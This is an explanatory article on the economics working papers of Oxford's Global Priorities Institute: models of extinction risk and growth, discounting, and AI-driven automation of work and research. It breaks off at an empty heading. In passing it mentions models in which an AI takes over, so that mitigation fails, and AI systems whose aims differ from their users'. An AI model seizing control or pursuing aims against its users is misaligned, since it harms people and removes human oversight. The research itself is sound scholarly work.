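# The economics working papers of the Global Priorities Institute, 2019 to 2025

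## The institute, its economists and the working paper series

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its researchers studied how people with limited resources can do the most good, if everyone's good counts equally. At first, most of them were philosophers. GPI planned early on to work on economics but developed a body of economics research only later, and it added psychology last. Its economics papers deal mostly with economic growth, the risk of human extinction, the weight that policy should give to the future, and the possible effects of artificial intelligence on output and wages.

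A working paper is a research article that its authors circulate before a journal has refereed it. In economics the wait can run to years, and in the meantime people read, cite and criticise the working version. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gave each paper a number and a year. In *All GPI working papers*, it described the series as draft original research on topics central to its agenda, by researchers at GPI "and elsewhere". Much of the best-known economics in the series came from researchers outside GPI.

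### A late start for the economists

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher, was the founding director, and the fourteen oldest papers in the series are all philosophy. An economist from the Paris School of Economics visited GPI in the summer of 2019. A year later, in *An introduction to global priorities research for economists*, he reported that every paper in the series was still philosophy, that GPI had only just hired its first two postdoctoral economists, and that it hoped to add about five economics papers soon. He also passed on a student's complaint that the economics parts of GPI's research agenda read as if philosophers had written them.

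Six economics papers followed, all with 2020 numbers. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (No. 5-2020, the lowest number of the six), built a climate model in which warming can wipe out future generations. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth* (No. 6-2020), examined whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely. Millner and Heyen (2020), in *Prediction*, compared the value of short-run and long-run forecasts. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, surveyed models of AI and growth. Bernard (2020), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested a quicker way to estimate a policy's long-term effects. Jones (2020), in *The end of economic growth*, analysed how a shrinking population affects the supply of new ideas.

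The numbered economics series runs from 2020 to 2025, but one of its papers, *Existential Risk and Growth*, existed as a draft a year earlier. Aschenbrenner (2019) dated the preliminary "Version 0.5" 2 September 2019, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2019) posted the abstract that month. At least four texts have had this title, so a citation needs to specify the version. They are the 2019 draft, No. 6-2020, the rewritten No. 13-2024 by Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), and a version whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution in December 2025.

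Eva Vivalt, the University of Toronto economist who took over as director, thought the institute's economics work had so far been largely theoretical. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt asked for more careful empirical work, a wider network of economists at other universities and a move into psychology. Some later papers fit that plan. In 2024 the series included a randomised study of cash transfers of different sizes in the United States, a comparison of money with food aid, and an attempt to use stock prices to measure AI-driven risk.

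### Twenty-seven papers

GPI's complete list has about 110 entries, 27 of which are counted here as economics. These are the papers that GPI filed under economics in its *History of GPI*, either in the listed version or a later one, plus the two studies of cash and food aid, though the one on food aid could pass for psychology. Aschenbrenner's and Bernard's papers each count twice because GPI reissued them under new numbers, so the 27 entries cover 25 separate projects. For four papers, the year is inferred from their place in the list, between neighbours with known numbers. The count leaves out one borderline case, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's paper on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, which addresses a cost-benefit question but which GPI filed under philosophy.

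| Subject | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential and catastrophic risk | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Population and income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Discounting and population ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Public goods and giving | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Evidence, forecasting and policy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
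| Cash and food aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 27 |

The smaller strands are public-goods funding, evidence for policy, cash transfers, population ethics (how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people), AI risk in stock prices, and the delegation of decisions to AI. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, examined a scheme that tops up private donations and favours projects with many small donors. They found that when people are unsure of one another's preferences, the scheme is efficient only under knife-edge conditions, and the inefficiency grows with the size of the population. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, modelled a crowd whose members all contribute to a common harm, and an expert who knows how bad the harm will be and cares only about social welfare. If the crowd is large enough, the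 expert cannot convey this knowledge, and everyone acts on what they already believed.

*Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which junior deputy ministers were trained in the usefulness of empathy. The training raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type.

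### Papers that GPI wrote and papers that it hosted

In its history, GPI distinguishes its staff from its research affiliates, who held posts elsewhere. By that classification, seven of the 27 papers have at least one staff author. Another four are by Philip Trammell. GPI lists him as an affiliate, but he gave the institute as his address on all four. Six more are by affiliates at other universities, among them Charles Jones of Stanford, Maya Eden (then at Brandeis, later at Zurich) and Antony Millner of Santa Barbara. The remaining ten are by outsiders, and include Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, which he published from Columbia University, and Pitsuwan's *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk* (2022), about a game in which each generation decides how far to experiment with a dangerous technology.

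The most prestigious journals mostly took papers from the hosted group:

- Jones's population paper went to the *American Economic Review*.
- Eden's *The cross-sectional implications of the social discount rate* (2021) went to *Econometrica*.
- Millner and Heal's *Choosing the future* (2021), a review of how governments pick discount rates, went to the *Journal of Economic Literature*.
- Bård Harstad's paper on conservation went to the *Journal of Political Economy*.
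- Millner and Heyen's went to *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*.
- Brandl, Brandt and colleagues' *Funding public projects* (2021), on a rule for pooling voluntary contributions, went to the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*.

By the time the institute closed, of the papers with a GPI author, Freitas and Maldonado's had been published in *Social Choice and Welfare*, Trammell and Korinek's survey was forthcoming in the *Annual Review of Economics*, and *Existential Risk and Growth* was still a working paper.

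GPI therefore doesn't deserve credit for every paper in its series. Jones's paper also appeared in the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet of this kind, and would have found readers without GPI. GPI's own economists made a narrower contribution on growth and extinction risk, and much of it is Trammell's.

Trammell was an Oxford graduate student and GPI research associate when he appeared on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021). Besides the two growth papers, he wrote *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), about donors who differ in patience, and a 2024 paper on ethical consumerism. His Oxford thesis, *Public goods in the short and long term* (2024), combines his interests in growth and public goods. Its first chapter treats technological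 development as a public good that can bring about another, safety from extinction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his 2019 draft at Columbia. He thanked Trammell, who later became his co-author, for "generous mentorship". He also thanked two Oxford organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, for their support.

### The last agenda and the closure

The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda*, published in November 2024, set out what its economists wanted to work on next. They chose questions that bear on altruistic decisions and that few people had studied, reasoning that research has diminishing returns. One half covers general problems of setting priorities: how donors crowd each other out, whether anyone can reward accuracy in forecasts that come due after the forecaster's death, how to choose a welfare criterion, and how far one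 trial's findings apply elsewhere. The other half applies economics to catastrophes, AI, population, inequality and government across generations. The economists also wanted to use the theory of incentives, which normally concerns employers and employees, to study AI systems whose aims differ from those of their users.

They noted that the literature on the economics of catastrophes is small and almost entirely about climate change. They defined a "global catastrophe" as any event that could kill a tenth of humanity or do comparable social damage. This is a much wider category than the existential catastrophe of the growth papers, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

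The agenda was a draft first version, and the institute closed about eight months later. In its own history, the institute gave the date of the closure but no reason. It also recorded fourteen placements from its predoctoral programme, which prepared young economists for doctoral study. These included placements at Chicago, MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

Trammell had by then moved to a postdoctoral post at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he studied the automation of nearly all work and helped run a 2025 course on the economics of transformative AI. He is now a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and still holds a position at Stanford. He works there with Jones and Erik Brynjolfsson, according to Epoch AI's page *Phil Trammell*. By 2024, Aschenbrenner was at Situational Awareness LP, an investment firm.

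### Three tools

The papers on growth, risk and discounting share some machinery, and Aschenbrenner fitted all of it into a single formula in 2019.

The curvature of utility, γ, determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. In the utility function economists usually use, an extra unit of consumption adds welfare in proportion to c^(−γ), where c is the person's consumption. If γ is 1, a person twice as rich gets half as much welfare from an extra pound. If γ is 2, they get a quarter as much. If γ is above 1, welfare also has an upper limit, however much a person consumes.

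As consumption grows, safety becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Suppose γ is 2, consumption (c) starts at 1, and utility is 2 − 1/c, with the utility of death set at zero. A tenfold rise in consumption lifts utility only from 1 to 1.9, and an extra unit of consumption then adds a hundredth as much utility as before. The value of a year of life therefore rises from one year's consumption to nineteen years' consumption at the new level. Aschenbrenner took this mechanism from earlier work by Robert Hall and Jones on health spending and the value of life.

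Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less just because it comes later. At 1% a year, welfare a century from now gets about 37% of the weight of welfare today. A separate parameter, γ, measures how much less extra consumption counts for richer people, whenever they live. A government's social discount rate, the rate at which it converts future consumption into present consumption, usually reflects both.

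The hazard rate, δ, is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk for that period, and the probability of surviving the period is e to the power of minus that sum. For example, a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to 0.1 over a century, so humanity's chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. At the same hazard, the chance falls to 37% over a thousand years and to about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand years.

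Any constant hazard, however small, therefore eventually ends in catastrophe. Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the hazard falls fast enough for X, the cumulative risk over all future time, to stay finite. If the same 0.1% shrinks by 1% every year, X is just 0.1, and the 90% is then the chance of surviving for good. That figure leaves out natural causes of extinction, which Aschenbrenner considered negligible compared with man-made ones. It also leaves out a slow, irreversible spread of global authoritarianism, because his model treats a catastrophe as an event after which welfare is zero forever.

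In the formula, the value of the future is the sum of utility at all later dates, with the utility at each date multiplied by its discount weight under ρ and by the probability that anyone is still alive. A constant hazard rate δ therefore has the same effect as adding δ to ρ. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and the standard of living stays constant, the whole future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare to someone with no time preference and about 48 years to someone with a ρ of 2%.

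## Does faster growth make human extinction more or less likely?

Faster growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, but it also makes people richer sooner, and richer people will give up more for safety. Aschenbrenner, later joined by Trammell, has studied since 2019 which effect is larger. Every version of *Existential Risk and Growth* mostly favors growth, though the latest makes the narrower claim that some positive growth rate is the safest. Whether that is a reason to speed up growth today depends on how much of the danger comes from existing technologies and on whether governments respond to the danger.

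### Consumption against safety

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, the economy makes consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H. Safety goods include pollution control, secure laboratories and better locks on nuclear weapons. People work in one sector or the other, as workers or as scientists, and the scientists' ideas make the workers more productive. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × C^ε × H^(−s)

The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and s measures how strongly safety goods lower it. (Aschenbrenner wrote β for s, but the 2024 paper uses β for what is called q below.) C and H are totals, not amounts per person, because a nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads. If C and H both double, the hazard rises when ε is larger than s and falls when ε is smaller.

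If a fixed share of people always works on safety, growth makes the world steadily safer when ε is below s and steadily more dangerous when ε is above s. A planner who maximises welfare can do better by moving people into safety work as the world gets richer. The table shows when humanity has any chance of lasting.

| | Fixed share for safety | Planner, γ at or below 1 | Planner, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
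| ε below s | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance |
| ε moderately above s | None | None | Some chance |
| ε far above s | None | None | None |

When ε is moderately above s, the outcome depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is above 1, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption grows without limit, and the planner keeps moving people into safety work fast enough for the hazard to shrink exponentially. If γ is below 1, that relative value levels off. The planner still moves people into safety work, but only fast enough to hold the hazard constant, so a catastrophe eventually occurs.

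When ε is far above s, catastrophe is certain whatever people's preferences. Growth in this model ultimately comes from population growth, since more people have more ideas. But a larger population also makes the economy larger and more dangerous, and here the danger outgrows safety technology even if nearly everyone works on safety. Halting population growth would only keep the hazard constant at a high level, and cutting consumption year after year would eventually make life worse than death. How far ε must exceed s for this to happen depends on how productive research is. On the estimates Aschenbrenner used, the threshold is a factor of between 1.5 and 3. He found this case "surprisingly possible", but set it aside because nothing anyone did would change the outcome.

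He had only weak evidence that ε is above s at all. Man-made risk seems to have grown over the past century, and the share of output spent on safety doesn't seem to have fallen, but he had no good data on either.

For a simulation, Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, ρ at 2%, ε at 0.4, s at 0.3 and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for centuries, peaks and then decays. This pattern is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after an older hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as countries get rich. In the simulation, humanity's chance of long-run survival is 19.3%. He then let the population grow by 2% a year instead of 1% for thirty years, as a stand-in for any lasting boost to the economy. The hazard is higher for hundreds of years afterwards than it would be without the boost, and anyone measuring it during that time would conclude that the boost was a mistake. But society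 also turns to safety sooner, and the chance of long-run survival rises to 20.8%.

Faster growth improves the chance of survival only if it lasts. Forty years of 2% population growth followed by forty years of none lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because the boom adds risk while it lasts and leaves people no richer afterwards.

The abstract of No. 6-2020 (Aschenbrenner, 2020) keeps the draft's main claims but omits its last sentence, a warning that catastrophe might be impossible to prevent.

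### Less time at each level of technology

The rewrite with Trammell, No. 13-2024, replaced the two-sector model with a simpler and more general one. According to the earlier abstract, acceleration typically lowers the risk of catastrophe. The later abstract limits this claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every technology equally.

In their conference draft of 7 December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world that has no safety policy. The hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. Some advances make the world more dangerous and others, such as vaccines, make it safer. Instead of adding up the hazard year by year, the authors add it up level by level:

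X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time, and with it the risk accumulated at each level. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.1% a year across some dangerous range of technology. Crossing that range in 50 years instead of 100 reduces its contribution to cumulative risk from 0.1 to 0.05, which raises the chance of surviving it from 90% to 95%.

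If the hazard never falls far enough, the cumulative hazard X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration doesn't change that, though a permanent one might make X finite. So in this setting faster growth either helps or makes no difference, while stopping growth makes catastrophe certain because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. The paper's example is a world thrown back to 1924. It might be safer for a while, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would end in catastrophe.

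All this assumes that the hazard eventually falls, and so far the model contains no reason why it should.

### How wealth buys safety

The authors therefore add a planner, who decides what share x of potential consumption people keep. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as output forgone because of bans on risky production. The hazard rate becomes

δ = constant × A^α × x^q

The exponent α measures how much technology raises the hazard, and q (β in the paper) measures how much sacrificing consumption lowers it. The paper assumes that q is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if people kept today's standard of living and put all further growth into safety. If q were smaller than α, the world could become safe only if consumption kept shrinking, and the speed of growth wouldn't matter.

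At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is still worth a lot and the future isn't yet worth enough to justify the sacrifice. So x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. At some point the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, and if γ is above 1, the hazard starts to fall.

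Survival also requires the hazard to fall fast enough. The planner weighs the welfare gain from consuming 1% more against the damage from a 1% higher hazard. The gain is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is now actual consumption, and the damage is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while the gain from further consumption keeps shrinking. The planner then has to reduce the hazard at the same pace as the gain to keep gain and damage in balance. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the balance holds at a constant hazard. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is still too slow for cumulative risk to stay finite. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting only if γ is above 1, which most macroeconomic estimates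 support, and in that case it has a chance however impatient the planner is.

The numerical example begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and today is year 75. Technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, ρ is 2%, α is 1, and q is 2. Today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, and it peaks about 25 years from now. In the long run, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, while consumption grows by only 0.8% a year because a rising share of what people could consume goes to safety. Humanity's chance of survival from today is about 65%.

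If technology jumped ten years ahead overnight, the world would skip ten years of hazard that would have added about 0.011 to cumulative risk. This would multiply the chance of survival by 1.011, a gain of about 0.7 percentage points. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption, an acceleration spread over several years reduces risk by more than the time saved would alone, because the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful in the meantime. In this example, the planner starts sacrificing consumption only when the hazard peaks.

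These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The values of α and q were chosen partly to make the curve easy to read. The 2019 simulation used the same γ, ρ and current hazard, but gave a survival chance of 19.3% instead of 65%. Much depends on how quickly the hazard declines after its peak. Even in the 2024 example, cumulative risk from today is about 0.43, and only about 0.03 of it comes before the peak.

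If γ is below 1, acceleration can even do harm. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, but a society that stopped at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology might survive for a very long time before it happened.

### When the danger lies in developing the technology

The danger discussed so far is state risk, which comes from having a technology, whereas transition risk comes from developing it. A reader raised the difference in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the online post that announced Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation. The reader pointed out that drawing faster means reaching any black ball sooner, but doesn't change the odds of drawing one.

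The 2024 draft covers this case by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, so that it also depends on the speed of development. Without policy, doubling the speed of development halves the time it takes. If ζ is 1, the hazard doubles over that shorter period, so cumulative risk stays the same, as with the urn. If ζ is 2, the hazard quadruples and cumulative risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, faster development still lowers cumulative risk. If all risk depends on speed in this way, the safest course is to stop development altogether.

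Jones's models have a ζ of 1. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long a society should use AI if each year of use raises consumption by a fixed percentage and carries the same small chance of extinction. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated chance is about 4%. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, notes Jones's main exception, that people might accept more risk if AI could also lengthen their lives.

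A high γ makes people cautious in both models. In Jones's model, they give up further AI, because the world is safe if AI stops advancing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stopping would not make the world safe, so the planner gives up consumption to reduce risk while technology continues to advance.

Their planner also affects transition risk. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + q/(γ − 1), which can be well above 1. But in their numerical example the planner won't start for another 25 years, and until then the limit is still 1. They also admit that their formula makes acceleration look safer than it is, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. That is true of testing sewage for new pathogens, but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for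 itself.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, adapt Aschenbrenner's hazard formula to transformative AI and allow that mitigation may fail once an AI has taken over. Wealth that arrives after the takeover would then buy no safety, which removes the main benefit of getting rich quickly.

### Would anyone act like the planner?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result, in which protection improves over time regardless of technology, so that the hazard is A/(1 + t)². If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

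Some arguments about AI have this structure. The reader who brought up the urn cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI. Yudkowsky thinks slower growth is better because extra people and computing power help those building an unsafe AI more than those trying to build a safe one. Another commenter answered that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, not the time available, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the time. But the same commenter conceded that in the 2019 simulation, faster growth raises the hazard for centuries before it brings any benefit, which would be too late if AI brings the decisive danger within 50 to 100 years.

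Another option is to speed up some technologies and not others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that even a few years' head start for protective technologies could be valuable if transformative AI is near. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well be better than speeding up or slowing down everything.

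Carl Shulman objected to modelling decisions as those of a planner acting for the whole world. Such a planner, he argued, would never have built nuclear weapons and would have stopped COVID-19 quickly. States built the weapons because they feared being conquered, and that fear doesn't fade as they get richer. The reply was that short-sightedness matters more than rivalry. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as about its own citizens, it might pay ten times as much for safety, but if it cared about future generations as much as the present one, it would pay many orders of magnitude more. Shulman answered that patience can worsen conflict because it makes controlling the future more valuable. Some scientists argued for a preventive war on such grounds while America was the only nuclear power. The 2024 model contains no rival states, so it leaves his objection unresolved.

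Shulman and Thornley add that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by their own cost-benefit rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that actual policy may be far from optimal, but reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. That is a fair condition, but they don't estimate how badly policy would have to fail. They also stress that their argument isn't a case against regulation, since growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

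The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), called the 2020 paper one of the best arguments that today's danger is temporary, but he still doubted it. Thorstad noted that most people who fear extinction fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, while Aschenbrenner's hazard came from consumption. The 2024 paper includes technology directly in its formula and presents this as an answer to the criticism. Thorstad also argued that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. In the 2024 model, this objection becomes a doubt about whether q is larger than α, which the paper assumes.

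Ben Snodin objected to relying on fixed exponents. Safety technology might be weak today and powerful later, so someone who measured ε and s now would wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. An appendix to the 2024 draft partly addresses this objection by proving more general versions of the results on state risk without the specific formula. Snodin advised readers to change their minds only a little, but he considered a few conclusions robust, including that richer people would want to spend more on their survival.

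### The safest speed

By the 23 December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner had changed their question to which growth rate minimises cumulative risk. They write that earlier models of the trade-off between consumption and extinction treat a world without further growth as perfectly safe, which is wrong if some existing technology is already dangerous. They conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety up to that rate, above which people have to choose between the two.

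According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, transition risk can keep the safest rate finite. Faster growth adds to this risk when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1). But if there is any state risk, the safest rate stays above zero.

The safest speed of growth could be above zero but still below today's. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's speed, existing technologies account for 80% of cumulative risk and new experiments for 20%. Multiplying the speed by v multiplies cumulative risk by 0.8/v + 0.2v, which is lowest at twice today's speed (v = 2). If the shares are reversed, the safest speed is half of today's.

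The comments under the post that announced the first draft contain guesses on both sides. The reader who mentioned the urn used the philosopher Toby Ord's figures to estimate that ending growth would cut this century's man-made risk from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. A co-author replied that most of the risk in Ord's figures comes from technologies expected later in the century. The co-author guessed that about four-fifths of the hazard people face now comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and would remain if growth stopped.

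## What AI and falling population could do to economic growth

In rich countries, output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for about two centuries, and workers have received a fairly steady share of national income. These patterns are called the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in 1957. Trammell and Korinek, in a survey they first wrote for GPI and have revised several times since, call AI transformative if it breaks either pattern. The world economy has sped up before, in the Industrial Revolution, so growth won't necessarily stay steady. A shrinking population could slow it, because fewer people have fewer ideas.

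### Machines that replace workers

Trammell and Korinek start with an economy that combines capital, K, and labour, L:

Y = [(A × K)^r + (B × L)^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, A is the productivity of capital, and B is the productivity of labour. The exponent r (ρ in the paper) determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use 2% more machines per worker. When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and the scarcer one limits output. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. The consensus estimate for today's economy is no higher than 1.

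As an illustration, let A, B and L all equal 1, and let capital rise from 1 to 100.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 → 0.99 | 4 → 121 | 2 → 101 |
| Labour share | 50% → 99% | 50% → 9% | 50% → 1% |
| Wage | 0.25 → 0.98 | 2 → 11 | 1 → 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 1, however many machines there are. Long-run growth then has to come from making workers more productive, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. With an elasticity of 2, output rises thirtyfold. The labour share collapses, but the wage still rises from 2 to 11 because the extra machines make each worker more useful. Extra capital fails to raise wages only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

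Once machines can replace workers, output (Y) becomes nearly proportional to capital (K), so Y = A × K. The growth rate is then the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. Suppose A is 0.4, people save 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment adds 10% to the capital stock and depreciation removes 5%, so the economy grows by 5% a year. Doubling A to 0.8 raises growth to 15%. If A keeps growing by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years, and growth rises from 5% to 15% and then to 35%, with no upper limit.

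For this to happen, machines must also be able to build machines. The 2023 version of the survey covers a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can do everything else on their own but need human help to build more robots. Robots then raise the level of output but can't keep it growing. Growth sustains itself only if a unit of robot labour can produce more than one unit of robot labour.

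If a machine could do all human work, but at an enormous fixed cost, nobody would buy it today. As wages rose year after year, it would eventually become worth buying, even if it never got better or cheaper. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect fast growth and a collapse in labour's share of income at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it.

### When wages fall

Better robots can also lower wages, by drawing capital away from the equipment that people work with. Trammell and Korinek show this with a model in which robots do all the work in one sector and people use equipment in the other. If a third of the income in the human sector goes to equipment, wages rise only if the productivity of human work grows more than half as fast as that of robots.

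Scarce land is a second threat to wages, because workers have to share it with a growing stock of machines. Suppose land earns 5% of income and all technical progress goes into machines. Wages then rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20, and fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

None of this determines what people will pay for work they want a human to do. Total spending on horses has gone up and down since motor vehicles replaced them, but it hasn't approached zero. Korinek's examples of work that may remain human include childcare, sport, religious services and overseeing AI.

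### One task at a time

So far, automation has been gradual and wages have risen. Trammell and Korinek explain this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which output requires many different tasks and none can easily replace another. When machines take over half of the tasks people still do, twice as many people are available for each task that is left, so automation has the same effect as making workers more productive. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year raises labour productivity by 2% a year, and this can continue indefinitely.

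The pattern no longer holds when machines can do all the remaining tasks, or when automation advances faster than the supply of capital grows. Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a similar model to macroeconomic data and assumed that all tasks would be automated in finite time. In the model, wages rose, then fell, and then stagnated at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise a solid result but not the final level, which depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly.

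Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have stressed that technology also creates new tasks for people, so a list of today's tasks is a poor guide to how far away full automation is. But people have a finite set of abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

### Machines that do research

The survey's second route to faster growth is through ideas. In the standard model, technology improves at the rate

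g = constant × A^(−β) × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. With a constant number of researchers, growth gradually slows toward zero. Steady growth requires a growing population, and the growth rate is then λ/β times the rate of population growth.

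If machines can do the research, capital replaces L. Capital grows with output, and output grows with technology, so better technology leads to more research. This feedback changes the exponent on A from −β to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each advance speeds up the next, and output becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 years in total. Physical limits would presumably prevent output from becoming infinite.

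The best-known estimate of λ/β, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about a third, which is far too low for an explosion. On that estimate, automating research would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, but growth would still fade if the population were constant.

Automating production as well makes the condition much easier to meet. Output then explodes when λ/(1 − k) is larger than β, where k is capital's share of income in production. With λ/β at one-third, k has to exceed two-thirds. Capital's share is about one-third today, and full automation would bring it close to 1.

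| Machines replace people in | Condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A constant, saving high enough | Faster but steady |
| Production | A grows steadily | Rises without limit |
| Production, with land earning 5% of income | A grows steadily | Much faster but steady |
| Research | λ below β | Faster, but only if the population grows |
| Research | λ above β | Infinite output in finite time |
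| Both | λ/(1 − k) above β | Infinite output in finite time |

The ratio λ/β might be higher for AI than for human researchers. The average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Correcting for that decline gives a ratio of about three-fifths. The ratio appears to be about 5 in semiconductors and above 1 in AI software, although neither figure accounts for what those fields gained from progress in other fields.

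Even a temporary burst could matter a great deal. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. If the virtual researchers worked out how to automate production, the faster growth would last.

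### From a vast range to a robust result

An early version of the survey had the subtitle "A Guide to the Vast Range of Possibilities". The 2023 version ends with a table of 25 scenarios, in which the effects of AI range from slower growth to infinite output. Trammell and Korinek mainly concluded that many ordinary models allow for dramatic change, and that economists had overlooked this because they were used to studying only cases with constant growth.

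The September 2025 version puts the models into one framework and has twelve scenarios. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026. Trammell and Korinek now call it a robust result that fully automating production would, on its own, dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share. They are more guarded about automating research, which the 2023 abstract said would speed growth further. The new abstract adds that it may not transform the economy in isolation.

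The 2025 text also rules out one of the early routes to a slowdown, in which, in some models, AI moves income from people who save to people who don't and the economy runs short of capital. It shows that when machines can replace workers and keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

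"Robust" here means that the result holds in nearly every standard model once machines can do all the work. The term does not cover whether or when machines will be able to do so, and the survey gives no probabilities.

### What could hold growth back

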